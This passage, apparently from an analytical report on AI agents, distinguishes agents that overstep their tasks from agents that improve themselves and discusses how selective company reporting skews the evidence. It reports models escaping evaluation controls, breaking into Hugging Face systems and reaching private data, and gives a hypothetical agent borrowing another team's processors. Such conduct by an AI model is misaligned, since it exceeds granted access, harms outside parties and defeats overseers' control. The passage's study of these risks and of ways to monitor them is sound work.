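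The most serious case OpenAI has disclosed is also about access. In July 2026, models under evaluation escaped their intended controls, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached a limited amount of private data. Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented incidents like these. OpenAI blames both its weak controls and models that became capable faster than it expected. An agent needs an opportunity as well as a motive, and better security can remove the opportunity without changing the motive.

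An agent can overstep its task without seeking greater ability, or the reverse. An agent that borrowed another team's processors to finish a report on time would have overstepped, but it would be no better at the next report. An agent with permission to edit its own tools might spend an hour writing a faster search program that it will use for months, which would improve its abilities without breaking any rule. An agent that borrowed the processors to retrain itself would have done both, but none of the OpenAI cases or the ROME case fits that description.

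### What companies choose to report

The lack of such a case is weak evidence, because these incidents become public through misalignment reports. OpenAI's framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between agents. An employee has no reason to flag an agent that had permission to write itself a faster search program. The reports will therefore describe many agents that exceeded their permissions and hardly any that improved themselves, even if self-improvement is much more common.

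The reports are also a poor guide to how common overstepping is. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI itself described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc". Journalists and outside researchers sometimes found incidents first, as when OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki page into a message board. A count such as 27 also means little without knowing how many summaries the model wrote. It would be 2.7 per cent of 1,000 summaries, but only about 0.0027 per cent of a million.

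Figures on automated research have a different bias. Anthropic published its estimate of Claude's share a few days after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid automation supports that call. But companies withhold whatever would help their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Rivals would especially want to know what makes self-improvement work, so outsiders are likely to learn how fast it is happening well before they learn what sustains it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

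Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, which they could use to look for self-improvement that nobody requested. The company already screens every action its agents take, so evaluators could pick out agents that have permission to edit their own tools but whose assignments are unrelated to self-improvement. They could then check whether agents on month-long projects edit their tools more often than agents with an hour of work, as the instrumental argument predicts.
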